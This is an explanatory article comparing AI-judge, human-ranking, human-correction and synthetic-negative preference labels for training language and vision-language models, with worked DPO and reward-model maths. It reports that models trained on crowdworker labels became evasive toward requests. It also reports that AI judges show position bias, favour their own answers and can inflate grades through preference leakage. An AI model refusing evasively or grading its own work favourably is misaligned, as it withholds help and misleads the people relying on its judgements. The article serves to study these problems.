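# Sources of preference labels for AI alignment: AI judges, human correction and synthetic negatives compared

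## What a preference label is and how a model learns from it

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any text, good or bad, so developers add a later stage of training that steers it towards the answers people want. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but comparing two answers is far easier. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on this kind of training, Lambert says a core reason the approach works is that both people and AI models find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

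The training data for this stage consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. The mark is called the preference label, the answer marked as better is the chosen answer, and the other is the rejected answer. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

In the classic set-up, human annotators supply the labels. Many developers now use an AI model as the judge instead, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Others skip the comparison and create a pair by deliberately making a good answer worse. The choice matters because the pairs are the main evidence of what people want at this stage of training, and the policy can learn any systematic mistake in them.

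### One photo, three labels

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text. Suppose a developer shows one a photo of three cups on a table and asks how many cups there are, and it answers, "There are two cups on the table." This is a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. The developer can create a preference pair from this example in at least three ways.

- **An AI judge compares.** The developer samples a second answer from the model, which happens to be "There are three cups on the table," and asks another model which of the two fits the photo better. If the judge picks "three", that answer becomes the chosen one. The result is a ranked pair, and a person could have done the comparing just as well.
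- **A person corrects.** An annotator reads the wrong answer and changes "two" to "three". The repaired text is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one.
- **A program corrupts.** The developer starts from a correct answer in an existing data set, and a program changes "three" to "two". The damaged text, a synthetic negative, is the rejected answer.

All three routes end here with the same two sentences in the same order, and the resulting file doesn't show which route produced it. In real data, two sampled answers usually differ in length, tone and detail as well as in the count, so the judge's label reflects all of these differences. A correction isolates the model's own mistake, whereas a corruption isolates an invented one that the model might never make.

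The last route also has a version for text models. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the letter condition and once without it. The developer then stores both poems with the full prompt and labels the first chosen and the second rejected, without anyone having to read them.

### Who judges, and how the pair comes about

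Preference data sets differ in who supplies the judgement, a person or an AI, and in how the pair of answers arises, though discussions often conflate the two. A pair can be ranked, meaning that someone samples answers first and compares them afterwards, or constructed, meaning that the way the pair is made already determines which answer is preferred. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) sorts published preference data sets for vision-language models on both counts, and four of those sets cover all four combinations. For LLaVA-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the better of two sampled answers. For RLHF-V, annotators corrected mistakes in model answers. For VLFeedback, OpenAI's image-reading model GPT-4V graded answers from a pool of twelve models, and for POVID, GPT-4V inserted mistakes into existing answers.

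| | Ranking | Construction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | LLaVA-RLHF (10,000 examples) | RLHF-V (5,700) |
| AI | VLFeedback (80,000) | POVID (17,000) |

Amirloo and colleagues list GPT-4V as the judge in the POVID cell, but it doesn't compare answers. It adds errors to an existing answer on request, and the original is assumed to be correct because of the data set it came from. In the cups example, a script that swaps number words does the same job without any AI.

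The grid also shows why results from different data sets are hard to compare. RLHF-V and VLFeedback differ in both the judge and the way pairs are formed, as well as in the number of examples, the images and the models that wrote the answers. Amirloo and colleagues undertook their study partly because each new data set had come with its own training method and often its own base model, so it was unclear what had caused a reported gain.

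More recent work still uses the column split. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, group injected errors and corrected answers as "intervention-based" methods and contrast them with "sampling-based" ones, which draw on the policy's own answers. For text, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, carefully separate the rows. In their notation, a single pair can have both a human label and an AI label, which may disagree, and a separate symbol denotes the model that wrote the two answers.

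### From comparisons to scores

The usual training methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the answer with the higher score wins a comparison more often, though not always:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (with the photo, if there is one), $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If "three cups" scores 2 and "two cups" scores 1, the first wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

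Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $m$ is the chosen answer's lead in score, $y_w$ the chosen answer itself, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over that set, $\phi$ the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and $\log$ the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss for that pair is 0.69. A lead of 3 points for the chosen answer brings it down to 0.05, and a lead of 3 points for the rejected answer takes it up to 3.05.

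In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. The penalty is $\beta$, a strength set by the developer, times the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

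### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They began from a known result: the policy that best trades score against penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the score in terms of the policy:

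$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to estimate in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so both answers in a pair share it, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. The awkward term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

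$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability under the reference model, which is the policy at the start of training. The log-ratio $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is positive if the answer has become more likely since then and negative if it has become less likely.

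Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training on the cups pair, the log-ratio is +2 for "three cups" and −3 for "two cups". The chosen answer is then about seven times as likely as at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The modelled probability that the chosen answer wins is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47, down from 0.69 before training. With a larger $\beta$ of 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a loss of 0.08. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point before the pair has little further effect on it.

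Each pair has less influence on the parameters as its margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that this influence is weighted by the probability the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 at this point in the example.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it falls whether the chosen answer becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. Log-ratios of +5 and 0 give 0.47 again, and so do 0 and −5. So do −2 and −7, where the chosen answer has dropped to about a seventh of its original probability. This last case is common, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement. The paper stresses that the lost probability must move to other answers. It does no harm if it moves to "I can see three cups", but the loss is just as low if it moves to the wrong answer, "There are four cups".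 In one of the paper's experiments, DPO training meant to make a Llama 3 model refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues link the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. This seems relevant to corrected and corrupted pairs, which may differ in a single word, although their experiments did not include vision-language data. Lambert is more cautious about the size of the problem, writing in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that its exact impact in practice is not well known.

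The loss has no term for the source of a label. A crowdworker's ranking, a GPT-4V grade and a scripted word swap all enter it as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The Bradley-Terry model describes a noisy judge who sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, so it fits constructed pairs less well, because their order is fixed. Xia and colleagues note that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO can overfit the pairs, and the penalty meant to keep the policy near its starting point then has almost no effect.

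### On-policy data

On-policy data consists of pairs whose answers the model being trained, or a close relative of it, wrote. In reinforcement learning the term is stricter and covers only output from the latest version of the policy. For preference data, Lambert describes the softer usage, in which answers from the current family of models count. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, define it by probability instead: an answer is on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, whoever actually wrote it. (A fixed threshold is a rough tool, since any long answer has a tiny probability, even under the model that produced it.)

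The three sources differ in whether the model being trained would produce the answers itself. When a judge compares two samples from the policy, both answers are on-policy. A human correction pairs an on-policy rejected answer with a chosen answer that the model did not write. Yang and colleagues generally class such corrections as off-policy, but by their own definition this depends largely on the edit. The model could easily have written "three" instead of "two", but probably not a paragraph that an expert has rewritten. With a synthetic negative, the chosen answer may be familiar to the model from earlier training. The concern is the rejected answer, because making an invented error less likely does little to reduce the errors the model makes unprompted.

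Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn a chosen answer that is far off-policy. If a short answer starts with a probability of one in 10<sup>20</sup>, training could make it ten trillion times more likely, a log-ratio of about +30. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that log-ratio alone gives a margin of 3 and a loss near 0.05, so the pair has almost stopped contributing to training. Yet the policy would still produce the answer only about once in ten million tries. Their stronger claim, that such an answer can never be learned, holds only in the limit where the starting probability reaches zero. A language model gives every string some probability, so in practice the difficulty is a matter of degree.

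Most published data sets fall short of the ideal. Amirloo and colleagues observe that the answers in them mostly come from models other than the one being trained, and that even answers sampled from the right model become outdated as training changes it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) starts from conflicting earlier results on how much this matters. Some suggested that sampling during training was important, while others found fixed data sufficient.

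### Why the chosen answer may be wrong

A preference label compares two answers only with each other. Suppose the model's two samples for the photo are "two cups" and "five cups". Both are wrong, but a judge can mark "two cups" as better because it is closer to the correct count of three, so the pair is usable.

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) built whole training sets this way. They sampled ten answers to each question, threw out every correct one, and had language models judge which of the remaining answers were less wrong. These judgments agreed with an objective measure of wrongness at most 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DPO on these pairs still made the trained model's answers less wrong on average and, in the best case, turned 7.0% of them correct.

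*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner demonstration using bold section headings, which have no value in themselves but are easy to count. The starting model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the figure to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a three-heading answer was preferred to a two-heading one raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference cut it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers and went far past both.

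The same effect appears on ordinary benchmarks, but it is small. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs written entirely by weaker models. Imitating the chosen answers lowered the model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5.

The 81 headings also illustrate a risk of preference pairs, which indicate a direction for the model to move in but not where to stop. Ranking "two" above "five" could teach the model to count more accurately or merely to prefer smaller numbers, and one pair does not determine which. A comparison also cannot teach the model about an error that both answers share, a weakness Yang and colleagues identify in pairs sampled wholly from the policy. If both samples say "two cups" and differ only in wording, even a perfect judge can rank them only by wording. The correct count, "three", then has to come from a person's correction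 or an answer already known to be right.

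## The case for AI judges

Supporters of AI judges start with the practical advantages. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that labels from an AI judge cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. AI labels also arrive as fast as the model can run. One model with one set of instructions labels every pair, whereas human annotation is split among many people with different habits.

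A more distinctive argument is that developers can give an AI judge written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic point out that human feedback usually consists of tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to read and understand their combined effect. Developers can inspect a short list of principles and easily amend it.

Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, such as "I can't answer that", and models trained on their labels became evasive. The team later decided that it wanted replies that explain the objection. New instructions to raters would not change the existing labels, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the reward model trained on them continued to favour evasion. With an AI judge, a developer can edit the judge's instructions and have it label the pairs again. When models trained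 on AI labels began to give overly harsh replies, the team reworded some principles to discourage this. The change seemed to help, although the team reports this only as an impression.

AI judges may also be useful in the future because people find it hard to evaluate the work of systems that outperform them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this difficulty as one reason for the interest in AI preferences. According to Bai and colleagues, the judge has to become more capable along with the model it supervises and stay aligned with what people intend.

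*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI labelling as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The case for AI judges therefore depends on how closely the model's probability matches the person's, and on how training handles the difference.

### From sampled answers to a stored pair

The developer collects at least two answers to each prompt, from the model being trained or from a pool of other models. Some pairs are more useful for training than others. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), methods that tended to pair two strong answers produced worse DPO training data than random pairing, because the answers differed too little for the model to learn much from them.

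Lee and colleagues build their judging prompt from an introduction to the task, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They can also ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it chooses. Wording made only a small difference on summaries, where the plainest prompt matched human labels 76.1% of the time and the best one 78.0%. Replacing the plain introduction with detailed rating instructions raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Developers can write their principles into the prompt, but a longer prompt doesn't reliably increase agreement with human labels.

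**Reading the verdict.** The simplest method is to let the judge write its choice and record the winner. Lee and colleagues instead read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. The result is a soft label, for instance 0.8 for "three cups" and 0.2 for "two cups". A reward model can learn from it with a small change to the loss in the previous section:

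$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary loss. Otherwise the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so a label of 0.6 trains the reward model toward a gap of about 0.4 points, and a label of 0.99 trains it toward a gap of about 4.6.

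Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they asked the judge to reason first, it usually named a winner in its reasoning, which pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, which by the formula above limits the target gap for any single label to about 0.4 points.

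The developer asks the judge again with the two answers in reverse order and averages the results. If the judge gives the answer "three cups" 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is 0.75. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) uses plain verdicts instead and counts a pair as a tie if the verdict flips with the order.

Standard DPO requires a winner and a loser, so developers usually discard ties. Some data sets store the scores and the judge's written reasons with each pair, so later users can check individual labels or weigh the criteria differently.

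### From harmlessness labels to image questions

Constitutional AI used AI preference labels only for harmlessness. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the team trained a new model to imitate the rewritten versions. That model then produced two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and a separate judge model chose the less harmful answer. Crowdworkers supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. The team trained one reward model on both sets of comparisons.

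The judge saw one principle per comparison, drawn at random from a list of 16. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using the same one each time. Before relying on the judge, the team had tested language models on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

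In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended AI labelling to general requests. For each of 63,967 instructions, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each one write an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score meant and required it to give a reason with each score. They also showed it all four answers to an instruction at once, so that it would score them by the same standard.

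Splitting the judgement into four criteria seems to have helped a little. A reward model trained partly on the averaged scores predicted human choices in four other data sets 71.0% of the time, against 69.9% for a version that used a single overall score. On one of those data sets, made up of answers to web-search questions, the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. However, GPT-4 gave the overall scores to one answer at a time, which it did not do for the separate scores, so the gain may not come from the separate criteria.

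Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to images in *VLFeedback*. They collected 82,400 instructions covering 67,000 images and had at least four of their twelve models answer each instruction. GPT-4V scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. In each pair of answers, the team chose the one with the higher average score, and they discarded ties. Four answers per instruction would give about 494,000 pairs. The data set has 399,400, and ties presumably account for most of the difference.

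The three criteria were less separate than they look. Scores for helpfulness and faithfulness had nearly the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suggest that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced the judgement of whether it matched the image. If so, a fluent, useful-looking answer could get too high a faithfulness score despite containing a hallucination.

The design is still in use. Melikidze and colleagues draw answers from 30 openly available models in 12 families and have a large language model score each answer from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four criteria. They use an AI judge to run large controlled comparisons at lower cost, and state that they do not aim to replace human judgement fully.

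### How often AI and human labels agree

Researchers usually check an AI judge by having people label some of the same pairs and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. That rate means little unless it is compared with how often people agree with each other.

| Study and judge | Material | AI with people | People with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Summaries | 63% | 69% |
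| | Helpfulness | 72% | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 L | Summaries | 78% | 73–77% |
| | Helpfulness | 69% | not given |
| | Harmlessness | 72% | not given |
| Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 | Mixed requests, ties allowed | 60% | 55–58% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4V | Questions about images | 76% | 76% |
| | Attempts to provoke harm | 71% | 69% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 78% for PaLM 2 L, the largest Google model Lee and colleagues tested, covers only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident, and it comes from the best of eleven prompts tried on those pairs. Li and colleagues checked 200 pairs per row, so their margin of error is about six points. Cui and colleagues allowed ties, so guessing would score 33% in their test, compared with 50% in a two-way choice. Their 60% and the 69% for PaLM 2 L on helpfulness are both about two-fifths of the way from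 guessing to perfect agreement.

A score of 72% against 70% doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. The highest score a judge can reach depends on how people's disagreement is spread across the pairs. If 82% of people prefer the same answer on every pair, two people picked at random agree about 70% of the time, and a judge that always chose the popular answer would agree with a random person 82% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree with each other 70% of the time, but even the best possible judge reaches only 70%. A judge that always picked the most common label could never score below the human rate, so the 63% on summaries points to real mistakes by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

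Cui and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 picks the answer most annotators prefer. GPT-4 agreed with single annotators 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time. Each annotator agreed with the majority of the other two and GPT-4 60% to 63% of the time. In their data, GPT-4 was closer to the group's view than a typical member was.

Much of the disagreement between people also reflects taste rather than carelessness, and no judge can match everyone on such pairs. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of Anthropic's human preference data, the collection that supplied the helpfulness pairs for both Bansal and Lee. Of the cases where annotators disagreed, 28% involved a highly subjective question, 29% involved different criteria, and 37% involved the same criteria applied with different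 thresholds.

All four judges in the table date from 2023 or early 2024, and current models are far more capable. Within the PaLM 2 family, agreement on summaries rose with model size, from 62.7% for the smallest model to 73.8% and then 78.0% for the largest. I expect newer judges to improve most where the old ones were plainly wrong, and little where people disagree. Li and colleagues give examples of plain errors, in which GPT-4V misread the image. In the cups example, a judge that miscounts the cups as two will mark the wrong answer as better, even if its instructions are clear.

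### Position bias

AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the same position twice, and so chose a different summary each time. The largest PaLM 2 model did this on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, and the other two nearly always chose the one shown second.

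Averaging over both orders corrects position bias well, but it doubles the number of queries. Suppose the better answer has an advantage of $d$ on the scale inside $\sigma$, and the favoured position adds $b$. The two queries then give the better answer probabilities of $\sigma(d+b)$ and $\sigma(d-b)$. Their average is above one half whenever $d$ is above zero, so position no longer decides the winner. However, averaging weakens the label. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the queries give 0.92 and 0.18, which average to 0.55, whereas an unbiased judge would give 0.62.

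A rough calculation suggests that much of a small judge's weakness comes from position bias. If averaged verdicts match human labels only by chance on pairs where swapping the order flips the verdict, the smallest model must match them on about 79% of the other pairs to reach its overall 62.7%. The equivalent figure for the largest model is 84%. The gap between the two models is therefore 5 points on pairs with stable verdicts, compared with 15 points overall, although the smallest model's verdicts are stable on fewer than half of the pairs.

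Melikidze and colleagues score each answer in a separate query, which avoids the problem because the answers have no order. UltraFeedback puts four answers into one prompt, and Cui and colleagues do not list reordering them among their safeguards.

### Length and style

Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour longer answers and certain styles, but they do not measure this bias in their own labels. Even a slight bias could matter, given how far DPO overshot in the experiment with bold headings.

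As a control for length, Li and colleagues trained the same vision-language model on two sets of preference pairs, one labeled by GPT-4V and one in which the longest answer always won. The model started at 1,439 points on the perception part of MME, a benchmark of questions about images. Training on the longest-answer pairs lowered its score to 1,334, while training on GPT-4V's labels raised it to 1,540. GPT-4V was therefore rewarding something more useful than length, though the control can't show how much length contributed to individual labels.

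Human labels can also favor length. Lee and colleagues found that training on either human or AI labels produced longer summaries than the starting model wrote. When they corrected for length in comparing the models, both kinds of training still had an advantage over the starting model. The correction applies only to the evaluation, so any length bias in the labels remains.

Cui and colleagues tried to prevent the bias by including models of several sizes from the same family, so that answers in a similar style would vary in quality and style alone would be a poor guide to the score. They don't report how much of the bias this removes.

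### When the judge wrote one of the answers

GPT-4V judged the answers in VLFeedback and was also one of the twelve models that wrote them. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5, while the next-best model got 3.95. Li and colleagues treat this lead as a sign that GPT-4V is capable and therefore fit to judge, but this is circular because GPT-4V assigned the scores. GPT-4V was probably the strongest of the twelve models, so some of its lead is deserved, but the scores don't show how much of it comes from self-preference.

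The judge's own answers appear in only some of the pairs, which limits the possible damage. If all twelve models were equally likely to be drawn and four answered each instruction, GPT-4V answered about a third of the instructions and appeared in about a sixth of all pairs. The 76% agreement in the human check is an average over all kinds of pairs, so it doesn't show how reliable the AI labels are on pairs that include an answer by GPT-4V. Comparing human and AI labels on only those pairs would be a better test.

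Another of the team's controls simulated extreme self-preference by always marking GPT-4V's answer as the winner. Training on these labels lowered the perception score from 1,439 to 1,210, a worse result than the longest-answer rule gave. GPT-4V's actual labels raised the score, so it cannot simply have chosen its own answer every time. Keeping the judge's answers out of the pool removes direct self-preference entirely but may also exclude the best answers.

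### Preference leakage

Even after the judge's own answers are removed, bias can arise if the judge is related to the model being trained, for example because they belong to the same family or because one learned from the other's output. This bias is called preference leakage. The judge may reward traits that the two models share and miss errors that both make. If the same judge, or a closely related one, also grades the finished model, the grade can rise without any improvement that a person would notice.

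Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label their training data and to grade the model trained on it. They also had people and an unrelated AI judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, grade 266 of the same comparisons. The model's average win rate was 67.3% when judged by GPT-4, 64.3% by people and 76.1% by Claude. Leakage from the training labels should have made the win rate higher under GPT-4 than under Claude, but it was lower. However, the opposing answers came from older OpenAI models, so GPT-4 was related to both sides of the comparison.

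The averages also hide large disagreements. On one set of prompts, GPT-4 gave the model a win rate of 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%. On another, GPT-4 gave it 57.1% and people gave it 68.1%. Each set contributed only about 90 comparisons, so some of this is noise, but close agreement on the average is only weak evidence that GPT-4 and people agree on any particular kind of request.

AI feedback can improve a model even when the judge is closely related to it. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the starting model were the same model, and people still preferred the trained version's answers 66% of the time. Because people did the grading, biases shared by the judge and the model can't explain that result. To measure how much a related judge biases the labels, a developer would have to label the same pairs with a related and an unrelated judge, train one model on each set,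 and have people compare the two models' answers.

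## The case for human ranking and human correction

The purpose of preference training is to make a model give the answers that people prefer. Supporters of human labels argue that a person who picks an answer expresses a preference directly, whereas an AI judge's label is only a prediction of one. Supporters of human correction add that a correction shows where the error is and what would have been right, while a ranking shows only which answer is better.

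The first argument is strongest on matters of taste. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a data set from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot a program can't easily check. The number of cups in a photo, however, doesn't depend on anyone's preference. For such questions, the argument for using people is that they read the photo more reliably than the AI judge, an advantage that can shrink as models improve.

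### Why correct instead of rank

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, make the case for correction in detail. They write the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the quality people care about, such as being true to the photo. $Y_s$ covers shallow habits that correlate with chosen answers, such as a favourite phrase, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. Training should pick up $Y_p$. A model that picks up $Y_s$ learns to earn reward by using the favourite phrase. $Y_n$ adds noise, so the developer needs more preference pairs.

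Two sampled answers usually differ in all three respects, whereas a corrected answer and its original differ mostly in $Y_p$.

Correction also spares annotators from having to choose between answers with different flaws. Suppose one answer gets the number of cups right but their colour wrong, and the other does the reverse. Annotators may disagree about which is better, and whichever they choose will contain an error. An annotator who corrects an answer can instead make both the number and the colour right.

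### How RLHF-V works

Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing training set and some written by GPT-4 to ask for image descriptions. Muffin, a vision-language model with a 13-billion-parameter language model inside it, answered them. Annotators then rewrote each span of text that the image did not support and left the rest alone. The answers averaged 64 words after correction, with 2.65 corrected spans each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers. (The RLHF-V data set that Amirloo and colleagues list has 5,700 examples, so it is larger than the one behind these results.)

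The team then trained Muffin itself on the pairs, which means that the rejected answers were on-policy. Ordinary DPO uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word pieces it consists of. Every token counts equally, although the annotator objected to only a few of them. Dense DPO, the variant that Yu and colleagues introduced, replaces this sum with a weighted average:

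$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{changed}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

The term $p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $y_i$ given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The weight $\gamma$ is larger than 1, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones. Dividing by $N$ keeps the length of an answer from affecting its score. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. If 5 of an answer's 64 tokens changed, they make up 8% of the text but get 25/84, or 30%, of the weight.

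The gain over ordinary DPO is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the loss depends on the difference between the two answers. Tokens before the first correction are identical in both answers, so they have the same probability in each and already cancel out in ordinary DPO. The extra weight matters mainly relative to the words after a correction, whose probabilities can change with the text before them.

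### How far hallucination fell

RLHF-V's headline result is a 34.8% reduction in hallucination from 1,400 corrections. This is the relative fall in the share of answers with an error about objects, from 33.6% to 21.9%, when people checked 146 answers by hand. The share with any hallucination fell by a relative 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

Not all of that came from the corrections. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on VQAv2, a large set of image questions with short answers written by people, and they stopped cropping training images at random, since cropping can remove an object that the text mentions. They also tested the method with parts left out, which helps separate some of these effects. The table gives the share of the 146 answers with each type of hallucination.

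| Training | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muffin before training | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| With corrections, dense DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

In counts, the number of answers with a hallucination fell from 109 to 81 out of 146. Training on VQAv2 alone accounts for 14 of those 28 answers, ordinary DPO on the corrections for another 11, and the dense weighting for the last 3. A difference of three answers could easily be chance, and ordinary DPO did better than the dense weighting on errors about numbers. The evidence for the corrections themselves is firmer, because errors about objects did not fall with VQAv2 alone but fell by about a third once the team added the corrections.

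In a separate test on detailed image descriptions, the share of answers with an invented object fell much more, from 50.5% to 12.2%. A model can lower this figure by mentioning fewer objects, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image also fell, from 24.5% to 7.5%. The model did worse on parts of a benchmark that GPT-4 grades, losing four points in detailed description and six in complex reasoning, though it gained four in conversation.

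Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF in place of their own corrections, and found that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as the 2,200 rankings. The corrections had an advantage because they repaired Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compared another model's answers. A later comparison on a common model is the fairer test of the data. Whether the corrections help models other than Muffin is a separate question.

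Another experiment supports staying close to the model's own answers. When the team trained the finished model to imitate 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, the model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate went back up from 55.5% to 75.3%. Yu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to describe details it could not reliably recognize. A correction avoids this because it keeps most of what the model wrote.

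The corrector does not have to be human. Yu and colleagues expected that more trustworthy models would eventually supply such feedback, and *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that builds the pairs automatically by using one model to detect hallucinated sentences and then rewriting them.

### Edited answers in text models

Correcting text is harder to define than correcting an image description, because a weak essay has no single wrong word to replace, but developers have still used human edits for text. Meta's annotators could edit the answer they preferred, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the resulting ranking as edited, then chosen, then rejected. One prompt can therefore supply both a ranked pair (chosen over rejected) and a correction (edited over chosen).

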